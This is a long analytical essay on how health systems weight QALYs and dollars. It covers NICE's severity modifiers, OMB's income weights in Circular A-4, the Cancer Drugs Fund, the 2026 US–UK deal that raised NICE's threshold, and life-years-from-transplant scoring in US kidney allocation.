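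The argument is fair, but it applies more to some countries than others. Britain, Canada, Australia and Sweden use QALYs, while Germany and France mainly judge how much a drug improves on existing treatment. All of them also pay less because a single large buyer can bargain. A benchmark therefore mixes the effect of the QALY with several others that are hard to separate.

The 2010 law also probably does not forbid a benchmark based on foreign prices. It bars Medicare from using a QALY as a threshold, and a foreign price is not such a threshold, even if a foreign agency used one to arrive at it. The benchmark itself would not deny anyone a drug. A low price harms disabled patients only if the company responds by withdrawing the drug or not developing the next one, whereas Oregon's line directly set what the state would not pay for.

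## Do equity weights repair the measure?

The American bans stop officials from using the QALY to refuse care. Several other countries have kept the QALY and made some patients' QALYs count for more. If an agency applies an equity weight of 1.7 to a drug that yields 2 QALYs, it treats the drug as yielding 3.4. This has the same effect as raising the cost-effectiveness threshold for those patients:

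highest acceptable cost per QALY = threshold × equity weight

At £35,000 per QALY, the top of NICE's current threshold range, a weight of 1.7 allows a drug to cost up to £59,500 for each unweighted QALY it yields.

### From the end of life to severity

NICE introduced its first weight around the beginning of 2009, for drugs that extend the lives of dying patients. According to *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, by Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, patients had to have less than 24 months to live, and the drug had to extend their lives by at least three months. For drugs that qualified, NICE counted the gain at about 1.7 times its usual value. Most of these drugs were for advanced cancer.

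When NICE reviewed its methods, it found little evidence that the public values extra time for dying patients above other gains in health. There was better evidence that people want to give priority to severe illness in general, including illness that makes life miserable without shortening it. In January 2022 NICE therefore replaced the end-of-life weight with weights for severity. It measures severity by the future health that patients lose under current care, compared with other people of the same age and sex:

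absolute loss = QALYs expected without the disease − QALYs expected with it

proportional loss = absolute loss ÷ QALYs expected without the disease

The cut-offs in NICE's manual are:

| Weight | Absolute loss | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 12 QALYs | Less than 85 percent |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 QALYs | 85 to 95 percent |
| 1.7 | At least 18 QALYs | At least 95 percent |

If the two measures give different weights, NICE uses the higher one.

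### How the weights treat age

Suppose a younger patient could expect 20 QALYs without a disease and an older patient could expect 5.

| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs expected without the disease | 20 | 5 |
| QALYs expected with it | 5 | 0.2 |
| Absolute loss | 15 | 4.8 |
| Proportional loss | 75 percent | 96 percent |
| Weight from absolute loss alone | 1.2 | 1 |
| Weight from proportional loss alone | 1 | 1.7 |
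| NICE's weight | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Absolute loss favours young people because they have more health to lose. Wailoo and colleagues calculate that people over about 62 can expect fewer than 12 more QALYs after discounting, so they can almost never qualify on absolute loss, however ill they are. They can still qualify on proportional loss. But using both measures has an odd result in this example, where the younger patient loses three times as much health and gets the smaller weight.

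Children can qualify for the top weight after losing a smaller share of their expected QALYs than older people. In an example that NICE has used, a young child with spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, loses 24 QALYs, or 96 percent of what a healthy child can expect. That implies a healthy child can expect about 25 discounted QALYs, so a child qualifies by losing 18 of them, or 72 percent, while a 65-year-old has to lose 95 percent. In the past decisions that Wailoo and colleagues examined, all those with an absolute loss above 18 QALYs involved patients under 20, whereas the old end-of-life weight went almost entirely to people over 40.

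One measure rests on the belief that everybody deserves a fair chance at a long life, and the other on the belief that someone about to lose nearly all the healthy life they have left has a strong claim at any age. Both beliefs are reasonable. NICE gives each patient the benefit of whichever helps them more, but it hasn't found a principle that reconciles the two.

*Quantifying Disease Severity in Health Technology Assessment in Japan* (Enami, Yuasa and Ikeda, 2025) explains that Norway and the Netherlands raise the threshold for severe diseases instead of multiplying QALYs, though the arithmetic is equivalent. Norway uses only absolute loss, so it would treat the younger patient as the more severe case. The Netherlands uses only proportional loss, with ceilings of €20,000, €50,000 and €80,000 per QALY. The highest ceiling starts at a loss of about 70 percent, so both patients would qualify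 for it. Three countries that all give priority to severe illness would therefore rank these two patients in three different ways.

These weights do little to answer the disability objection. The earlier example had two patients who will die without treatment and would live ten more years with it, one in full health and one with an impairment weighted at 0.6. Each loses 100 percent of their future health without treatment, so each gets a weight of 1.7, and their 10 and 6 QALYs become 17 and 10.2. The disabled patient still gets 60 percent of the other's score. John and colleagues hoped to escape the QALY trap by favouring people who are worse off over their whole lives, but NICE looks only at future health, which both patients would lose entirely without treatment.

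### Does the public agree with the weights?

NICE based the sizes of the weights on its past decisions, not on public opinion. Its *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024) explains that the change had to be "opportunity cost neutral", meaning that it should not displace more care from other patients than the end-of-life weight had. NICE reviewed 364 past decisions and chose cut-offs and weights that would have kept the average weight roughly the same (1.119 instead of 1.125). The weight of 1.7 therefore reflects what NICE was already spending on dying patients, rather than an estimate of how much more a QALY is worth to someone who is severely ill.

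Surveys support giving some extra weight to severe disease, but NICE notes that the results depend on how researchers frame the questions and define severity. OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* surveyed a representative sample and found that people would start giving priority at a milder degree of severity than NICE does. The ABPI, the drug industry's trade association, paid for the study, and its members would gain if the extra weight applied to more conditions.

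In 2025 NICE commissioned a different kind of study, in which 30 members of the public discussed the question with experts over ten hours. Many accepted from the start that severe illness deserves priority, but when they had to rank four imaginary treatments, they often did so on other grounds. They ranked a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy first, mostly because it would help small children. They ranked a pancreatic cancer drug last, although the disease qualifies for a weight of 1.2, because it would give patients who were mostly over 70 just two more months. The asthma treatment did fairly well, although asthma gets no extra weight, because so many people have the disease.

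Many participants also became less keen on the weights when they learned that the money for a new drug comes out of the budget for existing care. Participants found the cut-offs arbitrary, and some asked why NICE didn't use a sliding scale. Thirty people can't show what the country thinks, but these thirty understood the trade-off better than most survey respondents.

NICE is planning a larger study of public preferences, which it expects to take about two years from the start of fieldwork.

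### The weights in practice

NICE's 2024 review covered 91 decisions under the new system. NICE had applied a severity weight in 35 percent of them, whereas it had applied the end-of-life weight in 18 percent of earlier decisions. Drugs for cystic fibrosis and hepatitis D now qualified for extra weight. NICE approved 84 percent of the treatments that received a severity weight, about the same share as under the old system.

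NICE's manual still says that all QALYs count equally except in special circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with an exception that applies to a third of decisions. *NICE's new methods*, a critique of the 2022 changes, calls this "making the exception the rule".

The average weight was 1.122 before the change and 1.125 after it, so NICE concluded that the change had been neutral. Wailoo and colleagues reached the same conclusion in December 2025, using confidential data on 555 decisions. Four of the six authors work for NICE.

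The industry disagreed, and NICE's own figures give it some support. One appraisal can involve several decisions about different groups of patients. When NICE counted each appraisal once, as the ABPI does, it found that the average weight had fallen from 1.157 to 1.102. NICE also estimated that the old rules would have given the 91 new decisions an average of 1.169, though it thinks this is probably too high. A drug for 50 people counts as much in all these averages as a drug for 50,000. Nobody has shown whether the NHS is spending more or less on severe illness as a result of the change.

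Cancer drugs lost some of their advantage. Of 22 decisions that would probably have met the end-of-life criteria, 14 got a weight of 1.2, seven got 1.7 and one got no extra weight. Under the £30,000 limit then in force, a drop from 1.7 to 1.2 cut the highest acceptable cost per QALY from £51,000 to £36,000. NICE still approved 20 of the 22.

The best-known refusal was of Enhertu, a drug for a type of advanced breast cancer. In 2024 NICE's committee gave it a weight of 1.2, which both the company and the independent reviewers had calculated from the cut-offs. Even with that weight, the cost per QALY was well above £30,000. In *We respond to NICE Board decision to not make changes*, the charity Breast Cancer Now called the new weights "pivotal" to the rejection. The manufacturers claimed that NICE had wrongly classed the disease as medium severity, according to pharmaphorum's *NICE blocks Enhertu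 use after pricing talks break down*. NICE blamed the manufacturers for not offering a fair price.

A weight of 1.7 would have cut the weighted cost per QALY by 29 percent. The price is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether that would have been enough. NICE backed the drug in September 2026 without changing the severity weights. pharmaphorum's *NICE finally backs Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer* (2026) attributes the decision to the higher threshold the government had agreed and to new quality weights, which tend to favour drugs that extend life.

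### Cliffs, categories and displaced patients

The argument over Enhertu shows the main advantage of a published weight. Everyone could see which judgement NICE had made and how much it counted, so campaigners could attack it directly. Nobody could do that when Oregon's commissioners moved treatments up and down their list by hand.

But a published cut-off also gives drug companies a strong reason to argue that a disease falls above it. If a disease takes away 94.9 percent of patients' future health, NICE will pay at most £42,000 per QALY to treat it. At 95 percent, it will pay up to £59,500. The percentage depends on assumptions a company can dispute, such as how old the patients are and how well they would do without the drug.

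Enami and colleagues show how much room there is for argument. They applied NICE's weights to 25 groups of patients in Japan, using both the manufacturers' analyses and those of public reviewers. The manufacturers' figures put ten groups above the ordinary weight and the reviewers' figures put seven. In three cases only the manufacturer's figures reached an absolute loss of 18 QALYs, and in each of them it had assumed patients who were 9 to 19 years younger. That need not be deliberate, because companies tend to rely on clinical trials, which recruit younger and healthier people. (Two of the three authors work for Pfizer.)

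The cut-offs also make the value of an improvement depend on whether it comes from one drug or two. Suppose a new drug raises the older patient's expected QALYs from 0.2 to 0.6. With a weight of 1.7 and a threshold of £35,000, that gain is worth £23,800. Once the drug becomes standard care, the patient's loss is 88 percent and the weight falls to 1.2, so a second drug that adds another 0.4 QALYs is worth only £16,800. A single drug that provided both gains would be worth £47,600, which is £7,000 more than the two drugs together. Giving patients less priority as they get better is reasonable, but then the second half of the single drug's benefit should get a lower weight too. A sliding scale would remove the jumps in the weight. If it also weighted each part of the gain by how ill the patient still was, it would value one drug and two drugs equally.

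NICE doesn't yet apply the severity weights to medical devices, and instead leaves its committees to consider severity in discussion. A device and a drug that benefit the same patients equally can therefore be valued differently.

Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite research suggesting that the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for about £13,000. If that is right, a drug approved at £59,500 per QALY takes about 4.6 QALYs from other patients for each one it provides. Even someone who thinks that a severely ill patient's QALY is worth 1.7 ordinary ones should reject that. Most of the excess comes from the threshold, which would displace 2.7 QALYs for each one gained even without the weight, but the weight makes it worse. NICE also doesn't know whose care it displaces, which surprised the participants in its public dialogue. Some of those patients may be severely ill themselves, but NICE has no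 way to give their losses the extra weight it gives to the drug's benefits.

Some researchers would weight health by social disadvantage instead. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* (2026) calculates such weights for richer and poorer neighbourhoods in England. The gap in life expectancy between the most and least deprived fifths is about 11 years if each year is weighted by quality, but 18.5 years if only years in good health count. If the assumed aversion to inequality is very strong, weights based on such all-or-nothing measures can be four times as high, because these measures count a year in less than good health as zero, the same as being dead. A weight meant to express a view about fairness can therefore depend heavily on a technical choice in the underlying measure.

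### Weighting dollars by income

In November 2023 the White House's OMB offered American agencies a weight for money. Its revision of Circular A-4 let them multiply each group's costs and benefits by:

weight = (group's income ÷ median income)^(−1.4)

The 1.4 is the elasticity of the marginal utility of income. It means that when someone's income rises by 1 percent, an extra dollar does them about 1.4 percent less good. Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget’s (OMB) Social Welfare Function*, works out the weights for a median household income of $75,000:

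| Household income | Weight | Weighted value of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 4.66 | $466 |
| $50,000 | 1.76 | $176 |
| $75,000 | 1 | $100 |
| $200,000 | 0.25 | $25 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.03 | $3 |

Suppose a rule gives $100 to a household earning $25,000 and imposes a $1,000 cost on a household earning $200,000. An ordinary analysis shows a net loss of $900. With equity weights, the benefit counts as $466 and the cost as $253, so the rule passes with a net gain of $213.

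The case for equity weights is that economists add up dollars as a stand-in for welfare, but a dollar means more to a poor family. *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025) argues that, with the weights, a dollar's worth of impact would represent the same welfare at any income. Sunstein (2024), writing about a similar circular on federal spending, agrees that the usual method can fail to maximise welfare and can be very unfair, but thinks the weights raise new questions.

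Viscusi's best objection is that regulation is a wasteful way to help poor people. Under the weights, a $25,000 house owned by a household with an income of $25,000 counts as $116,400. The government could spend that much protecting the house from floods, even though the owner would much rather have $70,700 in cash and lose the house. This objection is convincing if someone is offering the cash. But a regulator can't give the owner cash, and if Congress won't either, the only alternative to flood defences may be no help at all.

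The weights are also very sensitive to the elasticity. A household on $25,000 would get a weight of 3 at an elasticity of 1, and a weight of 9 at an elasticity of 2. Acland and Greenberg pool economists' many estimates of the elasticity in *Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting and Social Discounting*. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Distributional Weights Should Be Dropped from the Draft Circular A-4* objects that the formula makes a value judgement look like science. Viscusi adds that OMB put the formula in a footnote and that few readers could have turned it into weights. NICE's table is much clearer. OMB could have met most of this objection by publishing a table too and requiring agencies to show the unweighted totals first, as one of its peer reviewers recommended in *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis*.

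### Why deaths were an exception

OMB exempted deaths from the weights, so agencies would have kept one VSL for rich and poor. Its reasoning was that two effects of income cancel out. Poorer people would pay less for safety, but each dollar they would pay counts for more. If e is the income elasticity of the VSL, then:

weighted VSL = average VSL × (income ÷ median income)^(e − 1.4)

When e is 1.4, preventing a death is worth the average VSL whatever the person's income. But Viscusi points out that the evidence doesn't support such a high figure, and the agencies don't use it either. With the EPA's 0.4 and an average VSL of $10 million, preventing a death would be worth $30 million in a household on $25,000 and $3.75 million in one on $200,000. An agency that followed the welfare argument would have to treat a rich person's death as mattering much less than a poor person's, which is hardly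 more acceptable than the reverse.

Keeping one VSL avoids that but conflicts with the weights on everything else. The earlier drinking water rule gives each customer $100 worth of safety, at a VSL of $10 million, and adds $80 to each bill. In a town with half the median income, the weight is 2.64, so the $80 counts as $211 and the rule fails. In a town with twice the median income, the $80 counts as $30 and the rule passes. The poor town would get the rule only if it cost less than $38 per customer, while the rich town would get it at any cost up to $264.

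Agencies use a single VSL so that poor people don't get less protection because they have less money. Combining a single VSL with weighted costs would have given them less protection for that same reason, at least where customers pay for their own safety. The result is close to the lower VSL for poor places that Sunstein recommended in 2004 and agencies refused to adopt. That result may be right, but an agency could have reached it without noticing.

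Probably few did, because OMB rescinded the new circular in February 2025, only 15 months after issuing it (Dudley 2025, *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*). Viscusi had predicted in 2023 that any Republican or centrist Democratic administration would drop the weights. Every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter opposing them. NICE's weights have had plenty of critics too, but NICE built them to redistribute an existing allowance, after two public consultations in which the drug industry broadly supported the idea. By contrast, OMB's formula would have changed the value of almost every cost and benefit in federal regulation except the largest one.

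## Who may overrule the number at NICE?

NICE's severity weights adjust the value of a drug by a published rule. Its committees can also use their judgement to depart from the threshold, and since March 2026 ministers have been able to change the threshold itself.

### How a committee decides

A company that wants the NHS to pay for a new drug sends NICE its trial results and an economic model. Independent academics check the model, and a committee that includes doctors, economists and members of the public decides which estimate of the cost per QALY is most plausible. The committee also hears from patients, carers and specialists. If it recommends the drug, the NHS in England normally has to fund it within three months.

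The committee's freedom depends on the drug's estimated cost per QALY. Under NICE's manual, a drug with an estimate below the bottom of the range (now £25,000) normally passes on cost-effectiveness alone. Within the range, the committee considers how certain the estimate is and whether the drug has benefits that the QALY doesn't capture. Above the top (now £35,000), the committee needs an increasingly strong case on the same grounds. It may accept weaker evidence for rare diseases and for children, because trials in these groups are hard to run.

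NICE also accepts prices about 10 percent higher on average for certain treatments that can cure a disease, because it values their future costs and benefits differently. It accepted a higher price for a sickle cell gene therapy because patients with the disease face serious health inequalities.

*The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions* (Dakin, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) tested how closely committees had followed the cost per QALY up to the end of 2011. The cost per QALY alone correctly predicted 82 percent of decisions, but NICE approves most drugs, so someone who guessed "yes" every time would also have been right more often than not. A drug had a 25 percent chance of rejection at £27,000 per QALY, 50 percent at £40,000 and 75 percent at £52,000.

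So in practice the limit was well above the official £30,000. Some of the gap comes from the end-of-life weight, which NICE had used since 2009, and some may come from considerations that are hard to code in a dataset. Committees seem to have used their discretion fairly often, even though the study summarised by OHE found them very reluctant to cite equity explicitly.

NICE now recommends 91 percent of the medicines it evaluates, or about 70 a year. The threshold can still have an effect despite this high approval rate, because a company whose drug costs £45,000 per QALY can offer the NHS a confidential discount, and the public then sees only the approval.

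### The higher limit for very rare diseases

NICE assesses some drugs for ultra-rare diseases in a separate programme. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that the programme had no maximum cost per QALY until NICE brought in a sliding scale in 2017. The limit has since been £100,000 per QALY for a drug that gives each patient up to 10 extra QALYs, rising steadily to £300,000 for a drug that gives 30 or more.

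Under this scale, the highest acceptable price rises much faster than the health gain. A drug that adds 10 QALYs can cost up to £1 million per patient, and one that adds 30 can cost up to £9 million. In an ordinary appraisal, the limit for 10 QALYs is £350,000, or £595,000 with the largest severity weight. A small difference in how many people have a disease can therefore decide whether the NHS will pay for a drug, and companies and patient groups complain about this "cliff edge".

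NICE justifies the higher limit by the difficulty of developing drugs and gathering evidence when there are few patients. This is a reason to pay companies more, but it doesn't show that a QALY matters more when it goes to someone with a rare disease. A patient with a more common disease that is just as severe could fairly ask why the NHS will spend so much less on them.

### The Cancer Drugs Fund

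NICE's rejections of cancer drugs caused repeated public rows in the late 2000s. The Conservatives promised in the 2010 election campaign to pay for such drugs anyway, and the new coalition government opened the Cancer Drugs Fund that October. The fund had £50 million for its first six months and £200 million a year from April 2011. Doctors could apply to it for drugs that NICE had rejected or had not yet assessed.

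Ministers had kept NICE's threshold but created a fund for one disease that could pay for drugs NICE had rejected. Patients with heart failure had no such fund to apply to, even if NICE had rejected their drug at the same cost per QALY.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Cancer Drugs Fund* (2015) found that the fund had spent £968 million on more than 74,000 patients by March 2015, and had overspent its budget for the previous two years by 35 percent. It also found that the health department and NHS England lacked the data to tell whether patients had benefited. For several years nobody had properly collected information on how long the patients lived.

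Aggarwal, Fojo and colleagues (2017), in *Do patient access schemes for high-cost cancer drugs deliver value to society?*, instead used clinical trials to assess the 47 drug uses that the fund covered in January 2015. Only 18 had trial evidence of longer survival, and the median gain among those was 3.1 months. This method can miss some benefits. Patients in a trial's comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides a survival gain, and some drugs relieve symptoms without extending life.

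Even so, the fund seems unlikely to have been good value. It spent about £13,000 per patient. If the NHS could have produced a QALY elsewhere for about the same amount, patients had to gain, on average, an extra year of healthy life for the fund to break even.

In July 2016 the government put the fund under NICE's control. NICE now appraises every new cancer drug and can recommend it, reject it or send it to the fund. To enter the fund, a drug must have a plausible chance of being cost-effective once better evidence comes in. The NHS pays for it while researchers collect that evidence, typically for up to two years, and NICE then decides again. The fund's budget is £340 million a year, and companies must repay any overspend.

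This reform delayed the test instead of exempting drugs from it. It also gave everyone a reason to collect the data that the old fund had lacked. But withdrawing a drug is harder than refusing it at the start, so a committee may feel pressure to approve the drug when the test is finally applied.

### What does a new drug displace?

The £13,000 estimate comes from *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost effectiveness threshold* (2015), by Claxton, Martin and colleagues at the University of York. They compared 152 local health bodies in England that had spent different amounts on each type of disease, and estimated how much an increase in spending reduced deaths. Sicker areas spend more, which can make spending look harmful, so they used other local characteristics to separate the effect of money from the effect of need. They converted the deaths prevented into QALYs. Their central estimate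 was £12,936 per QALY, and they estimated an 89 percent probability that the true figure was below £20,000.

The conversion is the weakest step. Data on deaths covered only some types of disease, and the researchers had little direct evidence of how spending affects quality of life. They assumed that care which reduces deaths from a disease also reduces its other effects in proportion, and they extended the results to areas such as mental health, where few treatments measurably change death rates. Barnsley, Towse and colleagues (2013) at OHE argued in *Critique of CHE Research Paper 81* that assumptions like these leave the figure very uncertain. The 89 percent doesn't include most of that uncertainty, because it was calculated on the assumption that the basic approach is correct.

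The estimate is also for spending in 2008, and inflation alone would have raised it since then. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* puts later York estimates at £5,000 to £15,000 per QALY, which shows no sign of a rise, although the data behind them are old too. Raising the £13,000 figure by 50 percent would still leave it below the bottom of NICE's old range.

*Population-health impact of new drugs* (Naci, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) applied this reasoning to two decades of NICE's decisions, from 2000 to 2020. It combined the costs and health gains from NICE's appraisals of 183 drugs with estimates of how many people had used each one. About 19.8 million patients gained a total of 3.75 million QALYs, at an additional cost of £75.1 billion. At £15,000 per QALY, the figure the health department uses to estimate displaced care, the same money would have produced 5 million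 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS. The drugs therefore caused a net loss of about 1.25 million QALYs.

That loss depends on the assumption that the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for £15,000. The new drugs cost almost exactly £20,000 per QALY on average, so if a QALY elsewhere also costs £20,000, the net effect is about zero. If it costs £13,000, the loss is about 2 million QALYs. The calculation counts only patients' health, so it leaves out investment by drug companies. Drugs also get much cheaper when their patents expire, so an analysis that included decades of later use at low prices would give a more favourable result.

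Cost per QALY also varies widely around the average. The median was about £6,500 for drugs against infections and £30,000 for cancer drugs. The £30,000 is exactly the old official limit, which suggests that companies often set prices as high as NICE will accept. If so, raising the threshold would mostly raise the price of drugs that NICE would have approved anyway.

### A trade agreement sets the threshold

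NICE had no official threshold when it began in 1999. In 2004 it adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000, based on its committees' past decisions. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025) calls that range a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access. NICE left the range unchanged for more than twenty years, while consumer prices rose by roughly three quarters. Drug companies could reasonably say that the limit had become stricter every year without anyone deciding to tighten it.

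In 2025 they gained a powerful ally. President Trump was threatening tariffs on imported medicines and complaining that other rich countries paid too little for them. Companies were also cancelling or pausing investments in Britain. On 1 December the two governments announced a deal, and they published the text on 2 April 2026, the Thursday before Easter. USTR's *Arrangement between the Government of the United States of America* (2026) lists Britain's commitments:

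- raise NICE's threshold to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY
- adopt a new questionnaire for measuring patients' health
- pay 25 percent more for new medicines, after discounts, from April 2026
- double spending on new medicines from 0.3 percent of GDP to 0.6 percent by 2036
- cap the share of sales that companies repay to the NHS under the main rebate scheme at 15 percent

In return, the United States agreed not to impose new tariffs on British medicines until 19 January 2029, provided the major British drug companies keep to their own agreements with the American government. Either country can leave with six months' notice.

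American law stops Medicare from using a cost per QALY as a threshold, but the American government has now negotiated the threshold used in the United Kingdom. USTR's *Successful Conclusion of the United States–United Kingdom Arrangement on Pharmaceutical Pricing* records that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, presented the deal as progress against a system in which Americans pay high prices so that people elsewhere can pay low ones.

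The spending target may matter more than the threshold, because it commits Britain to a level of spending regardless of how much health the money buys. If NICE approves too few drugs at £35,000 per QALY to reach 0.6 percent of GDP, the government will have to raise the threshold again or find another way to pay more. BMJ Group's *The UK government must publish a detailed impact assessment* says further price increases may well be needed.

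### The new values for health states

The questionnaire in the agreement is a new version of the EQ-5D. The old version offered three answers to each of its five questions and the new one offers five, which raises the number of possible health states from 243 to 3,125. Someone with slight pain no longer has to choose between "no problems" and "some problems". NICE has also replaced the values the public gave to health states in the early 1990s with values from a new survey.

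Lamb (2026), writing for the drug industry's trade association in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns that the new values could restrict access to medicines that improve life without extending it. The table shows how this can happen, using illustrative figures for a condition whose quality weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

| Highest acceptable extra cost | Weight 0.5, limit £30,000 | Weight 0.6, limit £35,000 |
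|---|---|---|
| Two more years of life with the condition | £30,000 | £42,000 |
| Two years' cure, without longer life | £30,000 | £28,000 |

Under the new survey, extending life gains value and curing the condition loses it, as also happens when patients set the weights. Cures lose value here even though the threshold has gone up. The new survey may well describe public opinion better, but it has shifted money between groups of patients, just as a new equity weight would, and with far less argument.

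### Should ministers set the threshold?

When the government agreed to raise the threshold, it had no legal power to do so. Only NICE's board could change it, and the board had to justify any change by its effects on health and social care. *Prescription Drugs* (Merron, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, confirmed that the government was changing the regulations so that the health secretary could direct NICE to apply the new range.

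The new regulations, which came into force on 24 March 2026, let ministers direct NICE to raise or lower the threshold for ordinary drug appraisals and for ultra-rare diseases. Ministers still can't tell NICE what to decide about a particular drug. When ministers direct a change to the threshold, NICE no longer has to consult the public on the resulting changes to its methods, though it may choose to.

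The government argues that the threshold determines how much public money goes to new medicines, and that elected ministers should decide this. Unlike NICE, ministers can weigh jobs, exports and investment against health. NICE's chief executive, Samantha Roberts, agreed that spending is the government's decision.

This is a good argument for letting ministers set the threshold, but it does little to justify how they did it. The government announced the new range on 1 December, and on 9 December it began consulting on the power to impose it. Its assessment of the regulations put no figure on their costs or benefits because any effects would come from using the power rather than having it, but ministers had already said how they would use it. When the think tank Nuffield Trust asked for the assessment of the deal itself, the government refused, saying publication would harm Britain's economic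 interests and trade relationships (Nuffield Trust's *We need transparency about diverted NHS funds under US trade agreement*).

The Department of Health and Social Care summarises the consultation's 203 responses in *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026). Of these, 76 percent opposed ending the duty to consult and 14 percent supported it. Many respondents feared political interference in NICE's work, and some warned that the NHS would lose more health than it gained.

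Another result is nearly useless because people with opposite views had to give the same answer. The department asked whether the power should be limited to the standard threshold, and 57 percent disagreed. Some of them wanted ministers to have no power at all. Others, including many businesses, wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods, such as the discount rate.

The government went ahead with its main proposals. It replied that NICE "could not meaningfully consult" on a number that ministers had already chosen. That is true, but ministers could have consulted on the number themselves. They have promised only to engage with interested parties "as appropriate" when they use the power again.

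OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* takes a sensible middle position. It accepts that ministers should arguably set the threshold, but wants them to receive independent evidence through a regular process and to state what each change is meant to achieve. It also points out that NICE keeps a lot of discretion over how it applies the threshold. If committees respond to the higher range by demanding stronger evidence for drugs near the top of it, they could undo some of the increase. Ministers may not welcome that, because Britain has promised the United States not to let stricter controls on access cancel out the higher prices.

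### The challenges in Parliament and in court

The regulations became law without a vote, under a procedure in which they stand unless either House of Parliament objects in time. Two parliamentary committees raised concerns, according to UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026). A Lords committee found that the government had given too little information to explain the policy and how it would work. A committee of both Houses, which checks the legal form of regulations rather than their merits, reported that the regulations were an "unusual or unexpected use" of the power under which they were made.

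UK Parliament's *Health and Social Care* (2026) reproduces the motion that 38 MPs signed in April to annul the regulations. The motion lapsed when the parliamentary session ended on 29 April, along with similar motions in the Lords. MPs tabled another in June.

Two campaign groups, Just Treatment and Global Justice Now, have gone to court, arguing that Parliament established NICE's independence in an Act and that ministers may not use regulations to change an Act's intent. Nick Dearden of Global Justice Now sets out the case in the New Statesman article *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare* (2026). By 3 June, the groups had filed their claim and were waiting to hear whether the court would allow a full hearing, according to Just Treatment's *Resist Trump’s NHS attack* (2026). The joint committee's finding gives them some support, but what it called "unusual" may still be lawful.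 Even if the groups win, Parliament could pass the same power in a new Act.

### Who gains and who pays?

NICE expects the higher threshold to let it approve three to five more medicines a year. Pharmacy Business reported in April that NICE had already recommended drugs for brain cancer and stomach cancer under the new range. In November the industry's trade association estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). NICE won't routinely reconsider drugs it rejected under the old range, so some patients will miss out because their drug was reviewed before the change.

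Estimates of the cost vary widely. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, suggested around £1 billion. Official forecasts allow for annual spending on branded medicines to rise by £3.3 billion between 2025/26 and 2028/29. Karl Claxton, who led the York study, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the higher threshold alone would eventually cost about £5 billion a year, and that lower rebates would add a lot more.

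Raising the limit could cost billions, even though it would add only a handful of drugs, because most of the money would go on higher prices for the other 70 or so that NICE approves each year. Suppose a drug gives half a QALY to each of 20,000 patients, or 10,000 QALYs in total. At £30,000 per QALY, the NHS pays £300 million for it. If the company raises its price to the new limit, the NHS pays £350 million for the same drug and patients. At £13,000 per QALY, the extra £50 million would have produced about 3,800 QALYs elsewhere.

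Streeting denied that the government would cut services to pay for the deal. The department says the money will come from the £30 billion increase in its budget by 2028/29. Ed Wilson, a health economist at the University of Exeter, argues that this changes little, because the NHS could have spent the increase on shortening waiting lists or on medication reviews, which probably produce more health per pound.

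Dearden cites Claxton's prediction that by 2033 the deal will have caused more excess deaths than Covid. That prediction deserves more caution than the general point because it relies on projecting the effects of spending over many years, using a relationship that researchers estimated from local differences in much older data. It also depends on how far future governments keep to the spending targets and whether they give the NHS more money to meet them.

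The Cancer Drugs Fund was poor value, but it had its own budget, so auditors could add up what it spent and how many patients it treated. The higher threshold has no separate budget to audit. Unlike the patients who get a new drug, those who wait longer for a hip operation because of it will never know they were affected.

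## What happened when life-year measures were built into allocation algorithms?

NICE's committees can spend months on one drug before deciding whether to depart from the threshold. Transplant services don't have that long, because a donated organ lasts only hours outside the body. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, the UK has four or five organ donors a day, had 7,400 people waiting in March 2024, and uses software to rank patients for each organ. Oregon's commissioners could move a tooth cap down their computed list by hand before it affected anyone, but a fault in transplant software affects every offer until somebody fixes it.

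### American kidneys and years gained

For years the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American transplant rules, gave most kidneys from dead donors to whoever had waited longest. A kidney likely to last 20 years could therefore go to someone likely to live only five more. In 2003 OPTN's board ordered a full review, and a year later it told the reviewers to consider how much longer each patient would live with a transplant, according to a timeline in OPTN's later proposal.

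The measure they considered was life years from transplant (LYFT), an idea that Stedman, Ahearn and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years*, date to 1999. *Calculating Life Years from Transplant (LYFT)* (2008) sets out how to compute it:

LYFT = expected years of life with this kidney − expected years of life on dialysis

LYFT counts a year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year with a working kidney, which makes it a simple kind of QALY. Suppose a patient would live 10 years on dialysis. With a transplant she would live 20 years, 15 with a working kidney and then 5 back on dialysis. Her LYFT is (15 + 0.8 × 5) − (0.8 × 10), or 11.

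In September 2008 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN, 2008) asked for comments on a score for ranking kidney transplant candidates that combined life years from transplant (LYFT) with time on dialysis and the quality of the kidney. Older patients usually have fewer years to gain, so many of them would have ranked below younger people who were no sicker. Critics called this age discrimination, and OPTN dropped the LYFT ranking.

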